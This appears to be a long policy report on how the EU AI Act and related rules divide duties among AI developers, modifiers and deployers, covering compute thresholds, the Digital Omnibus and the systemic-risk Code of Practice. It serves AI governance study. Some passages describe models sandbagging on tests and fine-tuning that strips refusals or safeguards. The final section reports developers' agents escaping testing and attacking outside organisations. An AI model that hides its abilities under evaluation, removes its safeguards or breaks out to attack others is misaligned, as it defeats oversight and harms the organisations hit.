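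Regulators may find it hard to avoid the problem by never setting a standard below current practice, because they may not know what level the companies would reach on their own, and one standard may cover very different fields. In an example with one developer and three specialists, a common minimum for the specialists lowered safety in two of the three fields. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games that included both safety and performance. Safety fell when the standard was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

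The result depends heavily on the assumptions that safety brings in revenue and that both companies receive a share of the revenue, though not necessarily an equal one. If customers didn't pay for safety, the developer would invest nothing in it even without regulation, so a downstream standard couldn't make it invest less.

The most doubtful assumption is that safety is a single quantity that either company can supply. An integrator can add a citation check, but with hosted access it can't retrain a model that is vulnerable to jailbreaks. If the integrator couldn't make up for the developer's neglect at any price, it would have to leave the market, and the developer would lose revenue too. The danger of neglect is therefore greatest for faults that integrators can repair at a cost.

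Laufer and colleagues' model has only one developer, so a specialist can't switch to a safer supplier. The specialist also can't hold the developer to a promised level of safety by contract. Either option could discourage the developer from cutting back on safety. The regulator in the model can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly, which no real regulator can do. The model doesn't show that any existing law has lowered safety, but it does provide a good reason to check what developers do after a law places new duties on integrators.

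### Whom experts hold responsible

The largest survey on the question is a Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The experts came from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. Of the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository, they rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

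The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. After each of the first two, the experts saw how others had answered, read their anonymous reasons, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts rated seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The definition of responsibility combined how far an actor should lead efforts against the risk with its capability and causal influence. Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Affected people mostly received 2 or 3. Companies that supply computing power or data received comparatively low ratings. Deployers often received middling ratings, on which the experts agreed less.

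Vulnerability had almost the reverse pattern. Users and affected people received medians of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks, general-purpose developers typically 3 or 4, and infrastructure providers mostly 2. Saeri and colleagues observe that such a gap is normal in other industries, since passengers are the most exposed to air crashes but engineers and regulators have to prevent them. Aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make those responsible act. In AI, these are new or missing, so a developer can save money by taking fewer precautions while other people bear the added risk.

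Some panel members nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, so the panel was not a random sample of experts. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Participants needed relevant work experience or publications, so users and affected people had no separate representation. These groups might have rated their own responsibility differently, though probably not much higher.

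A panel like this can provide good evidence about who is able to reduce a risk. Whether an actor ought to do so is a moral question on which technical experts have no special authority, and Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreements over responsibility as largely normative. The survey also asked for one combined score, so a rating of 5 for developers could mean that they can prevent the harm, that they cause it or that they should take the lead. Such a rating can't settle the case of the medicines chatbot, where ability and control belong to different companies.

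The ratings are evidence against a regime that places no duties on general-purpose developers. They are less useful for dividing duties between developers and everyone else, because experts agreed most about the extremes. Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many actors share responsibility, nobody may accept it, which is the problem of many hands again.

### What if nobody can see the whole chain?

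All these rules assume that someone can identify the relevant actors and what each contributed. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh challenged this assumption in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Each company can see only a few links up or down the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". A scheme that gives each actor a clear role and matching duties may therefore describe a chain that none of those actors can observe in full.

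*Position is Power* (2025) explains that several organisations in a chain can each add to a model's standing instructions, known as system prompts, and that each can see only what it has added. Suppose a developer tells a model to be brief, an integrator tells it to sound confident and a deployer tells it not to send customers to human staff. Each instruction may be harmless alone, but together they could produce short, confident and wrong answers and leave customers with no way to reach a person. None of the three companies could find the cause from its own records.

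The value chain also keeps changing. Software in the 1990s had many makers too, but it was usually a single product from a single supplier, according to *AI in your supply chain*, a research summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Software companies now revise their products in short, continuous cycles, so a division of duties that fits a product in January may no longer fit in June, after the developer has replaced the model and the integrator has added a tool.

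One reply is that companies partly create the horizon themselves. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality often keeps knowledge of risks within one company, and a law can require companies to share some of that knowledge. But disclosure does little when a supplier doesn't know it has created a risk, or when the risk comes only from how several companies' products interact.

Another reply is that many duties don't require knowledge of the whole chain. The medicines firm can compare its model before and after fine-tuning without knowing who supplied the original training data. Under the Berkeley guide, integrators and deployers report serious faults to their upstream provider, so companies can learn about faults they can't see themselves. Such reporting works well for a fault in one component but less well for the three instructions, because each company could truthfully report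 that its own part was fine.

Thompson's "design responsibility" suits that case better. He would give named people the job of watching how an organisation's parts fit together and changing the structure when it produces failures. If they neglected it, everyone would know whom to blame, even for an accident with many causes. For AI, the overseer could be a public body with the power to collect records from every company involved in an accident. Thompson admits that good overseers are hard to find, because they need independence, but much of their knowledge has to come from close contact with the people they oversee. His solution also adds to the number of people who share responsibility, though their tasks are better defined.

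Singhal would use the burden of proof instead. A developer that keeps its methods secret would have to show that its model didn't cause a reported harm, while one that registered its training practices with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. This would give developers a reason to keep good records and check what happens further down the value chain. But a developer may have no access to an integrator's instructions or a deployer's logs, and would then have to answer for harms it couldn't investigate. It would be fairer for each company to bear the burden of proof only for the parts of the system whose records it controls.

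## Which duties does the EU AI Act give to each actor, and when do they shift?

The European Commission modelled its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on EU product rules, in which a maker states what its product is for and the duties depend on that purpose. A system for ranking job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. This approach doesn't fit a model that can rank applicants, filter spam and plan holidays, because its developer doesn't choose a single purpose.

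During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the final law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If an integrator builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, the model's developer has duties for the model and the integrator has duties for the tool.

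### Duties by role

| Role | Main duties | Do they apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Articles 53 and 54) | Document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere | Yes, since 2 August 2025, but models released before then have until 2 August 2027 |
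| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | All of the above, plus evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model | Yes, with the same exception |
| Provider of a high-risk system (mainly Articles 8 to 17 and 43) | Manage risks; check the quality of data; keep documentation and logs; supply instructions; make human oversight possible; ensure accuracy and security; assess the system before sale | No |
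| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it and report problems; keep logs; tell workers and other affected people about its use | No |
| Company that takes over as provider of a high-risk system (Article 25) | All the duties of a provider, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | No |

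High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and border control. The second is systems that are products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, or safety components of those products, if the product needs an outside assessment. Providers and deployers of other systems have much lighter duties, such as helping their staff to understand AI and, in some cases, telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

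The law firm's AI assistant probably falls outside both groups. Annex III includes tools that help courts research and apply the law, but not tools that help lawyers draft contracts. OpenAI therefore has duties as the provider of the model, while Harvey and the law firm have few under the Act, although they are well placed to stop an invented ruling from reaching a client. (The firm's professional duties and contracts still bind it.)

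The Act also gives few duties to companies that supply chips, computing power or training data. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's site for download, the developer is the provider, not the site, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

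### The two computing thresholds

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no numerical threshold, and a small company may not know whether its model shows "significant generality". The European Commission therefore uses an indicative test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ FLOP.

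A model's actual abilities override the training-compute threshold for classifying it as general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a versatile model below the threshold can still qualify.

The Act itself sets a higher threshold for systemic risk. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, which may be before training begins. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it can't rely on its safeguards to escape the classification, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having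 systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, but the models that count as "most advanced" change as the field improves. As rivals improve, the developer of an older model has a stronger case for dropping the extra duties, even though the model is no less capable than before.

The rules for counting FLOP create another weakness. A developer must include the computation used to generate unpublished training data, even data it later discards. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which it distils the new one. A developer could therefore train a small model on the answers of a much stronger one, give it much of the stronger model's ability and still stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission would then have to notice the small model and designate it.

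### What the open-source exemption removes

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to document it for the authorities or for companies that build on it, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of these developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because open weights reveal little about the data used to train the model. These exemptions don't apply if the model has systemic risk.

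To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information about its use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. Some Chinese open-weight models now come with special terms for large commercial users, so their developers may not qualify. A licence can still contain safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users.

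The exemption is based on the only partly true assumption that an open model is already transparent. An integrator can test the weights, but it can't tell from them which tests the developer ran or which faults the developer found.

### The one-third rule for modifiers

Under the Act's preamble, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission said in July 2025 that whoever modifies a model becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

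Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the one-third threshold at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10²² FLOP uses 0.04% of the original compute. It would have to increase its fine-tuning compute more than 800-fold to reach the threshold.

Most businesses that adapt a model to their own documents will never come close to the one-third threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. For a model with 500 billion parameters, 2 × 10²² FLOP is enough to train on almost 7 billion tokens, or about 50,000 books. Reaching the one-third threshold would take more than 5 trillion tokens.

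The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation, so under a fixed threshold, anyone modifying a large model would have become its provider more easily than someone modifying a small one. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold in 2025, but expected more to do so over time.

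A modifier that passes the threshold for provider duties has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties, including notification.

The rule doesn't apply to a developer's later changes to its own model, which the Commission treats as the same model throughout its life. It is less clear who counts as making the change when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. Control of the weights may be an important factor, so it could be the developer even if the customer chose the training data.

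### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

If a developer doesn't disclose how much computation it used and the modifier can't estimate the figure, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead. The cutoff for the modification then becomes one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original training | Line if the modifier knows or can estimate this figure | Fallback line |
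|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP, no systemic risk | 6.7 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback can be much stricter. A company that modifies the first model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% of the original training compute, becomes the provider only if it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it. A customer can therefore take on a provider's duties because the developer disclosed too little. This should be uncommon, because developers of open-weight models often publish enough for an estimate, and estimates may be off by up to 30%.

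### When the developer excludes the EU

Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in France. The model reaches the EU market inside the chatbot, so the European Commission would normally treat the American developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded any use in the EU, including inside other companies' products, the Brazilian company becomes the model's provider instead.

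The Brazilian company would then have to document training that it didn't carry out and may know nothing about. It could hardly comply without the developer's help, so the rule mainly discourages companies from building European products on such a model. The rule is fair to a developer whose customer ignores its terms, but less fair if the developer knows about the European sales, earns money from them and does nothing to enforce the exclusion.

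### Cheap changes with large effects

The one-third rule works only if computing effort is a reasonable guide to how much a modification changes a model, and there is good evidence that it often isn't. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on improving models after their original training. Most of the improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

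Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. A second company spends 1% of that on fine-tuning and improves the model's hacking as much as fivefold training would have. The model now performs on those tasks like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, double the threshold. But neither company has to assess systemic risk unless the Commission steps in. (A large gain on one kind of test doesn't make a model better at everything, so the comparison holds only for hacking.)

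A company can modify a model without further training, for example by giving it a web browser or writing a program that lets it plan and act as an agent. These changes don't count towards the one-third threshold, however much they add to the model's abilities.

Damaging safeguards takes even less compute. Williams and colleagues report that training on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, which made a model hostile on unrelated subjects, used 6,000 examples. If each had 500 tokens, repeating the experiment on the 500-billion-parameter model above would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is nearly two million times higher.

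The company that fine-tunes an open-weight model into a medicines chatbot would not become the model's provider either. If the chatbot counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the strict rules for high-risk systems will eventually apply to it. Otherwise, these rules don't require the company to check whether fine-tuning has worsened the model's answers on other subjects. The original developer doesn't have to check either, unless its model has systemic risk.

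The Commission could in principle treat a company as a provider for making a dangerous change that used little compute, because the legal test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third threshold is only an indication of that. However, the Commission also tells businesses in its FAQ that a modifier becomes a provider "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when it uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model. A company that relied on this answer could reasonably feel misled if the Commission then pursued it over a much smaller change.

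### Should the law regulate modifiers at all?

Regulators have strong practical reasons to leave most modifiers alone. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI note that the download site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modification, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. If every modifier had to produce a safety assessment, no regulator could read them all. Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small firms, which often know too little about the original model to assess it well. In early 2025 the researchers found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm.

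They consider three policies. A legislator could regulate modifiers directly, perhaps only those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. These modifiers would have to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on the company that made the change, but it is the hardest policy to enforce, and malicious modifiers will ignore it.

Another policy is to make the original developer guard against dangerous modifications, for example by adding stronger safeguards or restricting fine-tuning. Original developers are far fewer than the people who modify their models, and have more money and expertise. But they can't predict every modification, and might respond by forbidding useful ones.

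The mildest policy is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how the existing law on compensation applies to modifiers. It costs small firms little but may not reduce the risk enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, duties for original developers to address the risks from modification, and narrow duties for modifiers only where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The EU's approach is close to this for models with systemic risk, because their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The Commission set the one-third line partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that developers should anticipate the effects of at least some smaller modifications, although the Commission doesn't say so directly.

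The one-third rule is better suited to documentation than to safety. A company that uses that much computation has probably added a lot of new data, which other companies and copyright holders have an interest in knowing about. But the amount of computation is a poor way to decide who must look for dangerous new abilities. A narrower trigger would help. For example, the rules could require anyone who deliberately weakens a systemic-risk model's safeguards or trains it for hacking to test the model before and after the change. This would exempt almost every small firm that adapts a model for customer service or accounting.

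### Becoming a provider by changing the purpose

The amount of computation a company uses doesn't affect whether it becomes the provider of a finished system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds on it a recruiting tool that takes a job description and CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company hasn't trained anything, but under Article 25 it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a high-risk purpose.

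The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must help the new provider comply, but it can avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms that clearly bars anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one.

Everyday use of a general assistant is harder to classify. Schnurr imagines a company that gives one to all its employees. Personnel staff still rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. If it does, many ordinary employers would become providers, with duties designed for companies that develop AI products. If it doesn't, an employer could let the assistant's comparisons decide who gets a job and keep a person in the process only for appearances. A better test is probably how much the output influences the decision, but this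 is difficult to check from outside.

Article 25 is even harder to apply to AI agents, because it depends on someone changing the system's intended purpose. An agent connected to a company's files and email might begin sorting job applicants while carrying out a broader task, although nobody gave it that purpose. It is then unclear who changed the intended purpose.

A company can also take over as provider by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the tool to assess its employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds video analysis. Together these changes are probably substantial. Retraining the tool on newer applications or lowering the score needed for the shortlist might not be, even though either could change which groups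 the tool rejects.

Much depends on what the vendor planned for in its original assessment, since changes that it foresaw and assessed generally don't count as substantial. A vendor can define the system's scope broadly and do more testing at the start, or define it narrowly and leave more of the later reassessment to customers. (Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, although he wrote it independently.)

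Several small changes can also add up to a risk that nobody has to reassess. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set its alarms afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly but changes what its scores mean. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, and each vendor could show that its own product complies.

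### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 25 and 26, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
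| High-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The main reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Many national authorities weren't ready either.

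The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, which set the 10²⁵ threshold and the basic duties of model providers. It eased several duties for AI systems. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning. "Small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises, can now use the simplified documentation that the Act originally offered only to those enterprises. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must update with equivalent requirements by August 2028.

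Besides introducing the new ban, the Omnibus made the law stricter or easier to enforce in other ways. It spelled out the original supplier's duties to a company that takes over as provider, and made breaches punishable by fines. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, and for systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office, rather than 27 national authorities, would therefore supervise Grok on X under the AI Act.

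Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus leaves most of those demands in place. But the delay is a real loss for job applicants, who must wait another 16 months before the companies that provide hiring tools have to meet the Act's requirements on bias and human oversight.

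Some job applicants will wait longer for these protections, because the high-risk rules won't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that a vendor can keep selling new copies of such a system as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch a hiring tool before December 2027 and keep its design unchanged. That may be difficult if the tool is built on a hosted model, because the model's developer can retire the old version and force the vendor to switch to a new one. When many of these tools come under the high-risk rules could depend on whether such a switch counts as a significant design change.

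## What must developers of the most capable models do about systemic risk in the EU?

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for hiring tools and medical devices but left the duties of model developers in force. Article 55 of the AI Act sets extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk, mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't specify which risks to assess, which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

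Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) supplied these details in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which sets out a procedure in ten commitments. A company that signs the chapter promises to follow the procedure, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, which cover all general-purpose models. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three chapters. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

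Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove any legal duty. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of these models, the Commission's AI Office expects them to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Meta, which didn't sign, therefore has to show on its own that it meets Article 55, while a signatory can point to an agreed procedure.

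### The four risks and how others are added

Signatories must always assess four risks, however unlikely they think them.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making it much easier to acquire or use such weapons, or making an attack or accident much worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
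| Cyber offence | Making large, sophisticated cyberattacks much easier or more damaging |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

To find other systemic risks, a developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include the concentration of power and threats to privacy, mental health, economic security and the environment. The developer then keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires, among other things, that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

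Economic concentration, one of the harms on Maham and Küspert's 2023 map, can therefore be considered under the procedure. But the developer first decides whether to include it, and a longer list means more work. Sexualised images of real people are also among the examples. As a signatory of this chapter, xAI would have had to consider them for any Grok model with systemic risk, but it could have argued that much weaker models produce such images too. The developer's report to the AI Office must describe how it chose its risks, so the Office can at least challenge an omission.

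### Taking cyber offence through the procedure

Suppose a developer is training a model that it expects to be much better at hacking than its last one. The developer first needs a framework, a document explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For cyber offence, the framework must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that this model hasn't reached. The lowest tier might be helping beginners carry out known attacks, the next finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software, and the highest attacking a power grid without human help.

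The developer must decide which safeguards each tier requires and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. During training, it runs simple automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each doubling of the computation used, and it carries out the full assessment before release.

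Because cyber offence is one of the four fixed risks, the developer goes straight to developing scenarios, such as one in which a criminal gang uses the model to break into hospitals in several countries at once. The developer gathers information about past attacks and the abilities of competing models, then tests its own model. The evaluators must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so they may give it hacking tools, let it run for longer or fine-tune away its refusals. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most such evaluations.

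The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It can express the estimate as a label such as "moderate" or as a range of probabilities and damages. If it puts the chance of a major attack at 1% to 5% a year and the damage at €1 billion to €10 billion, the expected loss is between €10 million and €500 million a year. A developer eager to release the model has a reason to favour the lower figure.

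Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that users may get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. However, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code requires it to justify these criteria but sets no maximum probability of a hospital attack, so two developers with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions while both following the procedure.

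To reduce the risk, the developer can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, or let only vetted customers use its hacking abilities, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. These measures must withstand attempts to get round them. The developer must also protect the weights against theft, at least by insiders and by a team of about ten professional hackers with a budget of up to €1 million. (This security duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download, since stealing it would give a thief little. As open-weight models improve, the exemption therefore covers more models.)

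Developers must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. The report contains the test results, the safeguards, the reasons for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it harder for developers to show only flattering ones. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. It can let a developer that acts in good faith submit a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so a model may be in use for three weeks before the Office sees all the results.

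After release, the developer watches for misuse, reports serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the kind of harm, and updates its assessment when circumstances change. For its most capable models, it normally sends the Office a new report at least every six months.

### What a developer must foresee downstream

A model that is harmless in a chat window may be good at hacking once an integrator connects it to a code-testing tool and lets it run for hours. The Code therefore requires developers to test their models with the kinds of tools and software they expect customers to use. This includes setups already common for similar models, if developers know about them and can't rule out such use of their own model. Developers must also tell the AI Office what they have assumed about how the model will be used and how uncertain those assumptions are.

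With a hosted model, the developer can check many of these assumptions against its own traffic. For example, if it finds customers running thousands of copies together when it had tested only one at a time, it has to assess the new use. But a cloud company may hold the traffic instead, and even complete logs won't show what else an integrator has connected to the model.

The developer of an open-weight model knows much less about how it is used. It can search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, and give users a way to report problems. But if a gang fine-tunes a copy on its own computers, the developer may learn of this only from news of an attack, or never. Before publishing the weights, the developer can test a version without safeguards, on the assumption that someone will remove them. If that version poses an unacceptable risk, keeping the weights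 private is much safer than relying on monitoring after release.

Developers have the most difficulty foreseeing risks from combinations of models. A model might pass every test on its own but become dangerous when combined with another company's model that is better at planning. The Code lists interactions between models among the sources of systemic risk, but no developer can test its model with every other model, especially those released later.

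### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

A developer that tests its own model has an incentive not to search hard for faults that would delay its release. Signatories must therefore also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model before it goes on sale. If a developer searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without them but must treat their absence as an additional source of uncertainty.

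After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not sue evaluators who follow certain rules, or cut off their access, for publishing what they find. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Without this protection, researchers who depend on a developer for access might keep quiet about embarrassing results.

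Developers still choose who evaluates their models before release. The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. That will be hard to achieve in a small market, because a firm that earns most of its income from three or four developers can hardly afford to lose one.

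Neither kind of outside evaluation is compulsory for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the publication of the Code or have passed through the whole procedure, and the developer must know enough about its design and safeguards. The new model qualifies, separately for each risk, if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm;
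- it scores no higher on relevant short tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk; and
- no known difference between the models gives reason to expect a material increase in risk.

This spares a developer from repeating expensive tests on a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. It shouldn't exempt a much more capable model from those tests. Without its safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored more than twice as high as Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks, so Anthropic couldn't use Mythos Preview as the reference for Opus 5.5 on cyber offence.

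Gradual progress is harder to deal with. If each new model scores one point more than the last, the developer might call every increase minor and use each model as the reference for the next. After ten releases, the score would be ten points higher without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could object that the risk had materially increased, but it would be easier to prevent the problem by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

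### Who is responsible inside the company

Because the procedure involves hundreds of people, a company can easily create its own problem of many hands. The engineers may assume that the safety team will stop a dangerous release, while the safety team assumes that the chief executive has accepted the risk. Commitment 8 requires signatories to define and assign four responsibilities. The table shows one assignment that the Code presumes to be sufficient.

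| Responsibility | Task | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management, check it and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
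| Assurance | Tell the board or another independent body whether the process works | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

In the hacking example, the head of product is responsible for the risk and can't pass that responsibility to the safety staff. If she wants to release the model before a competitor does, the chief risk officer can challenge her assessment. Internal audit checks that the company ran the tests in its framework, and the board committee supervises all of this. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The risk officer, for example, needs time on the company's chips to check the model properly.

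The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on how to assign these four responsibilities, the area it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a detailed checklist. Developers must describe the assignment in their frameworks so the AI Office can find out before an incident who is supposed to act.

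This comes close to Thompson's idea of design responsibility. But a risk officer may still report to a chief executive who wants the release, and a small firm may give the supervising task to one board member. Commitment 8 also applies only within the company, so it doesn't make anyone responsible for a risk that arises between a developer, a host and an integrator.

### The agents that attacked outside organisations

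Incidents in the developers' own experiments were the first serious test of these rules. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached the download site Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises both cases.

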